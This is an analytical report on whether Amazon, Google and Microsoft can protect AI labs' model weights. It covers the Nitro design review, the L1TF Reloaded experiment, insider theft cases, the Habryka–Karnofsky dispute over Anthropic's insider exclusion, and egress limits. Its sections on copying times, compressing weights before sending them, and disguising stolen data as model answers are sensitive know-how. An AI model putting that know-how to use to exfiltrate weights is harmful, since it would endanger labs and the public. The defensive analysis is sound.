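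There is much less evidence about the rest of Azure. The Board did not examine the hypervisor, the storage service, the data centres or the systems on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Only its general finding about culture applies to them, and a large company can run one division much better than another. Microsoft may also take more care over a cluster for OpenAI, in which it has invested billions, than over a 20-year-old consumer login system, but this is unproven because neither company has published an outside assessment of those clusters.

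The verdict is also more than two years old, and the later evidence is mixed. The flaws of 2025 and 2026 deserve more weight than Microsoft's percentages, because Microsoft chose the percentages to represent its progress. On this evidence, Microsoft now protects its keys better and repairs reported flaws quickly, but in July 2025 its identity system could still fail for nearly all its customers at once.

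To keep this judgement up to date, the Board recommended that CISA check every year which of the security controls each major cloud provider had adopted and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It is unclear whether CISA ever began these checks. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and was still rehiring in late 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

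## What is known about the security of AWS and Google Cloud

It is hard to tell whether Amazon and Google protect Anthropic better than Microsoft protected OpenAI, because CISA does not check the providers every year. Amazon has published a detailed design for its servers and paid an outside firm to review it. Google has described how it rebuilt its defences after a serious intrusion. University researchers have attacked both clouds with the companies' permission. No government body has published an inquiry into either provider like the one into Microsoft.

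### How Nitro keeps Amazon's operators out

On a conventional cloud server, the provider's maintenance programs share a processor and memory with the customers' virtual machines, so an administrator who logs in to the server can usually read the virtual machines' memory.

Amazon's alternative is the Nitro System, which it has used for every EC2 virtual machine it has launched since early 2018. It has three main parts. Nitro cards are devices that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic independently of the main processor and memory. A security chip checks the server's software at startup and guards the firmware against unauthorised changes. The third part is the hypervisor, which AWS describes as "deliberately minimized".

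AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one of the devices, the Nitro Controller, as the only connection between the server and the control planes that manage machines, disks and networks. Their commands therefore reach the controller before anything else on the server.

AWS says no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Amazon's operators, including the most senior, maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits.

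This arrangement should help even if somebody forges an operator's identity. Storm-0558's forged tokens worked because Microsoft's mail service is supposed to provide mail to anyone with a valid token. Nitro's maintenance commands cannot return a customer's memory, so a forged token would not be enough to get it.

In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), Amazon said its employees had no way to access data that customers send to its Trainium AI chips or to the graphics processors it rents out. That data would include the weights of a running model.

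Nitro protects a virtual machine's renter from the people who run the underlying server, which suits a lab that runs its own models on AWS. On Bedrock, however, an Amazon team owns the account where the model runs, so Amazon would also need controls inside the virtual machine to keep that team from accessing the weights.

### What NCC Group reviewed and what it left out

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design (Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, gives the date). The reviewers examined seven claims:

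1. No employee can log in to the server.
2. No maintenance command can reach customers' content on it.
3. No employee can read customers' content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
4. No employee can read encrypted data that passes over the network.
5. Every maintenance command requires a check of the operator's identity and permissions.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
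7. Servers run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

In *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the review, Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the Nitro System's design fully supported all seven security claims. They noted that operators use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for using this kind of token. At AWS, the tokens expire quickly and cover only particular resources, and quotas limit how many servers an operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan judged that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

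The review depended heavily on Amazon's cooperation. Redford and Kuan interviewed several of Nitro's engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how Amazon built individual components. They therefore could not verify what Amazon told them or that the running system matched the design.

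They also excluded the code of the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards, the wider EC2 control plane and the physical security of the data centres. The control plane is a significant omission for a lab, because an attacker with a stolen identity could use it to copy a disk without accessing the server. The seven claims do not cover S3 either, where a lab might keep a finished model's weights.

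The review is good evidence that Amazon designed its servers to keep employees out, but weaker evidence that the servers in use today do so. In slides from a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) said that the review had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". A customer could easily misread that to mean that NCC Group had tested the system. AWS also said that it had written its limits on operator access into its service terms. A customer could therefore sue if it discovered that Amazon had broken them.

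AWS later hired NCC Group to review its managed Kubernetes service. This was also an architecture review, and AWS again reported a favourable result.

Amazon has since tried to provide stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Amazon used formal verification, a mathematical proof that the component's code meets a precise description of what it should do. Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, rather than only the cases that somebody tests.

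The proof applies to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the program that translates the code into machine instructions both work correctly. The component is available on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Saidi's announcement does not mention machines with Trainium or graphics processors. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would be much better evidence than its own announcement.

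### The Capital One breach

Nitro does not protect customers from their own mistakes. In 2019 the US bank Capital One was running a firewall for its web applications on an AWS server. A faulty setting let outsiders use the firewall to obtain the server's temporary AWS credentials. The firewall's account also had unnecessary permission to read the bank's files in S3.

In March of that year Paige Thompson, a software engineer who had left AWS in 2016, used the credentials to copy personal data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The files included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. Capital One learned of the theft in July from a stranger's email. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to manage the risks of its move to the cloud. Capital One also agreed to pay $190 million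 to settle customers' claims.

A jury convicted Thompson in 2022. She had found the bank by scanning for AWS customers with badly configured systems, not by using access left over from her old job at AWS. The case is therefore poor evidence about theft by a provider's own staff, although her experience there may have helped her recognise the weakness.

Under the shared-responsibility model, most of the fault was the customer's, but Amazon had some influence over how easy the mistake was to exploit. US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had already made such credentials harder to steal. Amazon said its service had worked as designed. In November 2019 it introduced a stricter way of issuing the credentials, which customers could choose to require.

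An AI lab could lose its weights in the same way if an engineer gave a web-facing server permission to read them. An attacker who took over that server could then request the weights with a valid credential, however well Amazon had protected its own systems.

### Google after Operation Aurora

Google disclosed in January 2010 that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and broken into specific Gmail accounts. The attack was part of a hacking campaign called Operation Aurora. The group behind it is also thought to have broken into the security company RSA in 2011 and stolen secret keys for SecurID, which tens of millions of people used to generate login codes.

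Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had also responded by adopting a "Zero Trust" network, in addition to the new tokens and automatic key replacement that the Board compared with Microsoft's methods. A Zero Trust network checks the user and the device at each request, even if the request comes from inside the company. On an older corporate network, a person or device that gets inside can often reach many systems without further checks.

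Google also began to require hardware-backed two-factor authentication to protect its identity systems. Employees confirm their identity with a physical device that responds only to the genuine login page, so an attacker who guesses an employee's password, or captures it on a fake page, still cannot log in.

Such a device would have stopped Midnight Blizzard from getting into Microsoft with a guessed password, but only if Microsoft had required one for the forgotten test account. Google's description shows that it chose a sound design, but not whether that design covers every old account and every company Google has acquired.

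The changes were also a response to an intrusion more than 15 years ago, so they are weak evidence of how strictly Google enforces the rules today.

### An attack on the separation between tenants

The best independent evidence about the security of AWS and Google Cloud comes from an experiment on how well they separate one customer's virtual machine from another's. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested an attack called L1TF Reloaded on machines they had rented from both providers.

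The attack depends on modern processors saving time by starting work on data before confirming that the program is allowed to access it. If access is not allowed, the processor discards the result but leaves traces from which an attacker can sometimes work out the data. L1TF, discovered in January 2018, is a flaw of this kind in older Intel processors. Cloud providers had added software defences that made the known attacks impractical but did not remove the underlying flaw, because a complete software fix would have slowed their machines too much. The researchers got past those defences by combining L1TF with another weakness that developers had considered harmless by itself.

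The results differed sharply:

| | Google Cloud (N1 machines) | AWS (C5 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked from the host | Enough to find other virtual machines on the server | Only non-sensitive data |
| Data leaked from another virtual machine | The programs it was running and a web server's private key | None |
| Detection by the provider's monitoring | None | None |
| Response | Fixed the second weakness and added a deeper defence | Fixed the second weakness; an existing defence had protected customers' data |

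The whole attack took 15 hours on average on Google Cloud, with other programs running and no inside knowledge of Google's software. On AWS, the researchers could not reach other customers' data because Amazon's hypervisor keeps that memory out of its own memory map. It is much harder to trick a hypervisor into loading data that it has no address for.

The tests put no real customers at risk because the researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on servers that no other customer was using. They told AWS and Google in advance. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers used the same hardware and software, so the result should apply to those too.

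The researchers reported the attack in May 2025 and published it that August. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid them $151,515, the highest tier of its reward programme for cloud flaws. Saidi, writing for Amazon in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, said that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk. CyberScoop noted that Amazon had sponsored part of the research. The attack's success against Google and failure against AWS are still better evidence than either company's assurances, because Hertogh and colleagues published their code and both providers reproduced the attack.

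The researchers did not conclude that security at AWS or Google was lacking, and they praised both companies for encouraging this kind of work. Their experiment still favours Amazon on this one flaw, but it does not show that Amazon would do better against a different flaw, or that its newer machines are safer than Google's newer ones.

An attacker would struggle to steal a large model this way. VUSec, the researchers' group, describes such leaks as slow and unreliable. At a hypothetical 10 kilobytes a second, copying the two-terabyte weights file from the earlier example would take more than six years. The attacker would also have to share a physical processor with the victim. A lab can prevent that by renting whole servers, which RAND already asks for at SL3.

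A small secret, such as a password or key, is a more realistic target. A lab might reserve the servers that hold its weights but run its websites, monitoring tools or code-building systems on shared ones. If one of those shared servers held a credential that could read the weights, an attacker could steal the credential slowly and then use it to copy the weights quickly. The proof of Amazon's new isolation component would not by itself rule out this attack, because the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and L1TF is a hardware flaw.

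### How much a clean record proves

Neither AWS nor Google has had a publicly known failure comparable to Storm-0558 in the past decade. Better security is one possible reason, since the Board compared their identity systems favourably with Microsoft's. But the Board recommended each of its controls because at least one large provider used it, so neither AWS nor Google necessarily used them all.

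The attackers' aims may explain part of the difference. Storm-0558 wanted US officials' email, which the State and Commerce Departments kept with Microsoft. The group had little reason to attack AWS, so AWS's record in those months did not come from resisting the same attack.

Intrusions at AWS or Google may also remain secret, either because no one notices them or because the provider tells only the affected customers. The Storm-0558 intrusion was discovered only because a customer analyzed a premium log, and the Board found that other providers also failed to offer such logs for all types of important business data.

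A calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose an observer thinks a provider is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong provider has a 10% chance of a serious intrusion over some period, and a weak one has a 40% chance. Let q be the chance that an intrusion becomes public. (All these figures are invented.) If the observer hears of no intrusion, the probability that the provider is strong becomes

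P = (1 − 0.1q) / [(1 − 0.1q) + (1 − 0.4q)]

If every intrusion becomes public, q is 1 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. If only three in ten do, it rises to about 52%, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the clean record.

An inquiry can also uncover faults that would otherwise stay hidden. The Cyber Safety Review Board's questioning of Microsoft revealed that the company had stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage. AWS and Google may have made similar decisions that nobody outside has had reason to investigate. Official approval of a cloud service does not rule out such faults, since the Board found that US government security requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and tokens.

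The public evidence therefore covers different parts of each provider:

| Provider | Main evidence | Who supplied it | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A government inquiry, two intrusions and later flaws | Microsoft, victims, agencies and outside researchers | Hypervisor, storage and AI hosting |
| AWS | A design review and the L1TF experiment | Amazon's staff and documents; university researchers | Wider control plane, S3 and how the identity system performs in practice |
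| Google | Its account of the changes after Aurora and the L1TF experiment | Google; university researchers | Storage, AI hosting and how consistently it applies its identity controls |

In 2023, Anthropic's main providers, Amazon and Google, probably had better protection than Azure against a stolen signing key. Microsoft's failures were specific and well documented, and Amazon's and Google's designs would have prevented or limited them. The case is weaker today because Microsoft has changed how it stores and replaces its keys. There is too little public evidence to rank the three providers on how securely they store weights and host AI models.

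Both labs now use several cloud providers, so even a reliable ranking of the providers' security would no longer show which lab is more secure. Anthropic could run Claude on its own Nitro machines with strong protection against Amazon's operators, but a weakness in the copy that Google runs or the version on Azure could still expose the same model's weights.

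## The provider's own staff and executives

Some of a cloud provider's employees can reach customers' machines or data without forging a token or guessing a password, as an outsider might. Providers need some of this "operator access" because people have to replace broken servers, install updates and investigate faults. An employee could misuse it to steal a lab's model weights, whether alone, for a foreign government, or on the orders of the provider's managers.

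### What each kind of employee can reach

Data-centre technicians have physical access to the servers. A running server is a better target than a stolen disk, because its memory holds readable weights, while the disk should contain only encrypted data. A technician with enough time and the right equipment could read data as it passes between the processor and the memory, or tamper with the firmware. They would first have to find out which of many thousands of servers hold the model. Labs also usually split a large model across many chips, so one chip's memory would hold only part of it.

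Administrators work through software and can do so remotely. Depending on their role, they may be able to read a virtual machine's memory or copy its disk. Providers commonly require administrators to request this access, and they limit how long it lasts and log what administrators do. AWS claims its Nitro servers give operators no access to customers' memory.

Executives seldom have server logins, but they have authority over the people who do. An executive could send a team into a data centre, tell the guards to expect it and have someone alter the entry records. Most defences against dishonest employees work only if the employer wants to catch them. A rule that two people must approve each request stops one dishonest administrator, but not two acting on an executive's orders.

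### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Foreign engineers could not handle the department's sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. The engineers explained what needed doing, and the escorts entered the commands.

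The escorts often knew far less about software than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, paid little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they had to trust the engineers because the escorts could not tell whether a command was malicious. An engineer could have presented a harmful program as a routine repair, and the escort might have run it.

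Microsoft replied that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. The case is evidence of a weak control, but ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to spy.

Within days of the report, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit. In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence law that bars people in China and certain other countries from the department's cloud systems.

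These changes protect a government customer, which can write its requirements into law. OpenAI and Anthropic have to negotiate any limits on who maintains the machines they use and where those people work, and neither has published such terms. Even a powerful customer may not know what to ask about. The department's former chief information officer told ProPublica that he had been unaware of the escorts.

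### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

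Prosecutors said Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. At the same time, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Later, while he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office in the United States.

Google discovered the earlier copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

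Ding stole documents containing his employer's secrets, not a customer's. A few thousand pages are tiny compared with a two-terabyte weights file, so an alarm for large transfers could miss the pages and still catch the file. The case is better evidence that an employee with legitimate access may steal AI technology for commercial gain, and that a provider with well-regarded identity controls can take more than a year to notice. Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, so documents of this kind could help an attacker understand the machines that run Claude.

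### Habryka's charge against Anthropic

Ding acted against his employer's wishes, but a provider's management could also order a theft. In November 2025 a dispute began over whether Anthropic had promised to protect its weights in that case. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had made this promise and was probably breaking it.

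Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that models with certain dangerous capabilities would meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, which meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and its own employees.

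Anthropic excluded three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model ...". A basic insider, whom the standard did cover, had no such access. Anthropic did not define the word "insider".

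Habryka's argument had four steps:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have corporate espionage teams, and the standard covers such teams without exempting those of Anthropic's own providers.
2. Anthropic offers Claude in many of the three companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in ordinary data centres without exceptional precautions.
3. A team with a senior executive's backing could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for example by altering entry records or diverting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
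4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He inferred the second step from public lists of regions and had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements. He based the fourth partly on an Anthropic paper describing protections that would make such theft much harder. Most of these protections were not standard practice in data centres, so he concluded that Anthropic's providers probably lacked some of them.

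Habryka complained that Anthropic had made a specific promise that it did not seem able to keep. He did not think the company had been especially reckless, and he was not sure that better security there would be good for the world.

He sent Anthropic a version of the argument, then published it a month or two later, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and that more kinds of attacker could now succeed, but said he was "really not confident" of this.

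### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's help. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

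Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. His main worry about current models was that individuals or small terrorist groups would misuse them, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that risk.

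Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He argued that if it included people at other companies, Anthropic could give unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive and still keep its promise. Karnofsky thought CISA's definition of an insider threat supported a broader meaning. One comment noted that RAND's report gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that there are others, but mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

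Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the definition referred to access to *systems* that process weights, a much looser condition. Karnofsky acknowledged he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he did not know why Anthropic had worded the definition differently.

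The size of the group matters because each additional person is another possible thief. If each of n people independently has a chance r of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose r, the chance that any one person attempts an attack, is one in 10,000 (an invented figure). The chance that at least one person tries is then about 0.7% in a group of 75 and about 22% in a group of 2,500. Most attempts might fail, but a lab that excludes the larger group from its security standard leaves out much more of the risk than one that excludes only the smaller group.

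In his last substantive reply, Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against every group in scope, including partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He also said that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought such protection unlikely when the exchange ended.

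### What the wording covered

Three readings of the exclusion came up in the exchange. The table shows whom the standard would have protected against under each.

| Reading of the exclusion | Provider's technicians who work on the servers | Provider's executives without authorised access to the weights | Provider's staff with authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Insider" means only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
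| "Insider" includes partners' staff, and access to the systems is enough (the definition taken literally) | Excluded | Excluded if they can obtain access | Excluded |
| "Insider" includes partners' staff, but only authorised access to the weights counts (Karnofsky's later explanation) | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading. Its list of attackers in scope mentioned "internal employees", and the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders reads naturally as dividing that group. A separate requirement covered deployments at other companies. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. A reader would reasonably expect any exemption for the partner's staff to appear there. Habryka's estimate of about a 75% chance that a neutral judge would side with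 him seems fair.

Karnofsky's later explanation also weakens his first answer. If only people with authorised access to the weights are out of scope, an espionage team without that access is still in scope, and so is the executive who sends it. Karnofsky could call Habryka's scenario out of scope if it required help from someone with authorised access, but it required only physical access to the machines.

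This does not establish that Anthropic broke its promise. Both men read the standard as covering most of the provider's technicians and executives, so whether the charge is true depends on how well Anthropic and its providers protected the weights. Habryka had general evidence that such protection is difficult, and Karnofsky had an impression based on incomplete knowledge. Clinton was best placed to know, but he gave no details that outsiders could check.

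### How likely such a theft is

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of work. He also guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year.

In his argument about motive, he asked readers to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on its having the best AI model, that stealing Anthropic's weights would make this 10% more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10%. If "10% more likely" means ten percentage points, his numbers imply an expected gain of 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). If the chance of getting caught is exactly 10%, the theft is profitable on average only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. If the chance is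 50%, that threshold falls to 6%.

Max Hodak, who debated the idea with Habryka on Twitter, thought the calculation missed the point because the theft would almost certainly be a serious crime, executives could go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft would be permanent. Habryka answered that executives under pressure do sometimes commit crimes, citing Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests although he thought it had less to gain.

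Hodak's argument is stronger for these three companies than the comparison with Volkswagen suggests. Volkswagen deceived regulators about its own cars, whereas a cloud provider that stole from a customer would give all its other customers a reason to leave. Cloud services are a large part of each company's business. Amazon has also agreed to invest billions in Anthropic, so stealing from Anthropic would damage its own investment. Everyone who entered the building, altered the records or later worked with the model would have to stay silent. Habryka's 6% therefore looks high for a theft approved by a company's leadership, although there are no data to calculate a better figure.

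Whether the theft would succeed is disputed. Another participant on LessWrong argued that Habryka had identified no specific weakness in the providers' controls, and a commenter on the November post cited Nitro as evidence that staff cannot just walk up to a server and read its data. Habryka replied that someone with unlimited access to the hardware would be able to defeat the protections on a typical machine running Claude. Nitro is good evidence that an administrator working at a keyboard could not read the data, but weaker evidence that a team able to open the server could not, because the outside review of Nitro's design did not cover the physical security of the data centres.

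Theft by one employee, or by someone a government has recruited, is probably more likely than theft approved by the company. It needs fewer people to keep quiet, and Ding, an employee of a large provider, was convicted of stealing its AI technology. But Anthropic's May 2025 policy excluded insiders working for a state under any reading of "insider". Most of the dispute was nevertheless about company-approved theft.

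### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and its protections against them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the ambiguous definition almost word for word. Sophisticated insiders are still people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, and they are still out of scope. Anthropic did not specify whether the term includes employees of its cloud providers. It still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 protections should withstand, but described the aim as protection against "most non-state attackers". It also said that customers could use Claude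 Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The model required ASL-3 protection.

Several of the ten security controls that Anthropic described in the report apply to its own workforce. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them. These rules would not stop a provider's technician, who could reach the server without asking Anthropic for access. Anthropic listed physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the threats it had analysed, but the public version of the report does not explain how Anthropic protects against a provider's staff.

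Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. Anthropic could use this check to refuse a provider's terms, but it does not specify what the terms must include.

The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even an AI developer's chief executive from getting round the developer's rules on using the model. It does not recommend an equivalent control on executives at the company that owns the servers.

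For the same level of AI, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, which does not yet exist, need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and also host Anthropic's, so such a regime could let Anthropic stop planning for attacks by them.

Outside readers disagree about how much the new policy binds Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on version 3.0, the blogger thezvi welcomed the recommendation on insiders but called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considered it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a company would not follow. It also noted that the new reports still depend largely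 on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. This matters a good deal for information about partners, because Anthropic reserves the right to remove details about the organisations it works with.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, notes that the report still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its scope. Anthropic believes that no leading AI developer can yet stop them. It also acknowledged that it was exposing its weights to more potential attacks as it added computing capacity at providers of "uneven security maturity". This is the closest Anthropic has come in these documents to agreeing with Habryka that a lab's weights are only as secure as its providers. The public version omits caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify the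 six, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern the providers.

The August report also gives evidence of how well Anthropic supervises other companies' workers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the outside vendors had vetted them. The fault also stopped Anthropic from recording the exchanges that the filters would have flagged. Separately, in April 2026, vendors' workers obtained a key that let them use the restricted Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the gap the same day.

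None of these workers had access to the weights, and Anthropic's later review of the unfiltered exchanges found no worrying misuse. A cloud provider is likely to vet its engineers more strictly than a vendor vets temporary raters. Still, Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a fault in a system it controlled. It would probably find misconduct by a provider's employee harder to notice, because the provider keeps the records of what its employees do.

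### OpenAI's framework and Microsoft's licence

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI calls for several layers of defence, including the physical security of data centres, as well as regular outside audits and giving people only the access they need. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not say which attackers its standard covers and which it excludes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI plans for a dishonest employee at Microsoft or Amazon, nor can they accuse it of breaking a promise about corporate espionage.

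Habryka's scenario applies less to OpenAI's weights at Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence already lets it use OpenAI's models and its executives have little reason to steal them. The greater danger there is that an employee takes a copy for someone else. Amazon also hosts OpenAI's models but has announced no comparable licence. At Amazon, OpenAI therefore depends, as Anthropic does, on the company's controls over its staff and on its executives judging that a theft would not be worth the risk.

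## Controls a lab can apply against its own provider

A lab can add its own controls to rely less on a provider's staff and executives. Approval rules and network limits are the simplest, but they often run on the provider's systems and fail if an attacker takes over those systems. Encryption and specialised hardware require less trust in the provider, because they aim to keep the model weights unreadable even to it.

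A lab can apply most of these controls only to models it runs itself. When Amazon or Google runs a model, the lab has to ask for protection in the contract. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic said outside partners must have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples included multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders, but not confidential computing or limits on outgoing traffic.

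### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, explain the reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people with powerful cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour, and that sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. Anthropic hopes this will make a stolen token useless on an attacker's own machines.

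A rule restricting access by network location could have obstructed Storm-0558, which used its forged tokens from rented servers. But the cloud provider's software usually enforces such rules. Anthropic, for example, says it uses "cloud-native policy enforcement" to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The provider's system applies the rule Anthropic writes, so an attacker who could forge an administrator's token or change the provider's software might be able to remove it.

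Approval rules also do nothing against a technician at the server or an intruder in the hypervisor, who does not have to ask.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a lab can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. OpenAI's 2024 design blocked data from going to addresses that were not on an approved list. The two methods work well together, because a rate limit can still slow an attacker who finds a way to send data through an approved address.

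The time needed to copy a file is

t = 8S / R

where S is the file's size in bytes, R is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, and at 10 megabits a second it takes about 9 days.

| Size of the stolen file | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
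|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |

The top row matters most because a thief who can run programs near the weights could shrink the two-terabyte file in the earlier example to half a terabyte before sending it.

A limit only helps if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. Microsoft took six or seven weeks to detect Midnight Blizzard. A lab that was equally slow would need a limit just below 1 megabit a second to keep a thief from finishing the half-terabyte copy within seven weeks. A lab should detect the theft sooner, because a steady flow of data out of a sensitive network is easier to spot than someone reading email. Anthropic intends its systems to block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

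The limit has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. In a made-up example, a service that sends 2,000 answers a second, each of 5 kilobytes, needs 80 megabits a second for the answers alone, and a thief might disguise pieces of the weights as answers. A research cluster that sends little to the outside world could have a much lower limit. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits, since ten exits with 10 megabits a second each would let a thief copy a terabyte in 22 hours.

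Anthropic expects its limits to eventually make it very difficult to steal weights undetected, even for an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". It has not said in these documents how low the limits are. To set them, its staff had to learn how data leaves the company's internal systems, which Anthropic says has already improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

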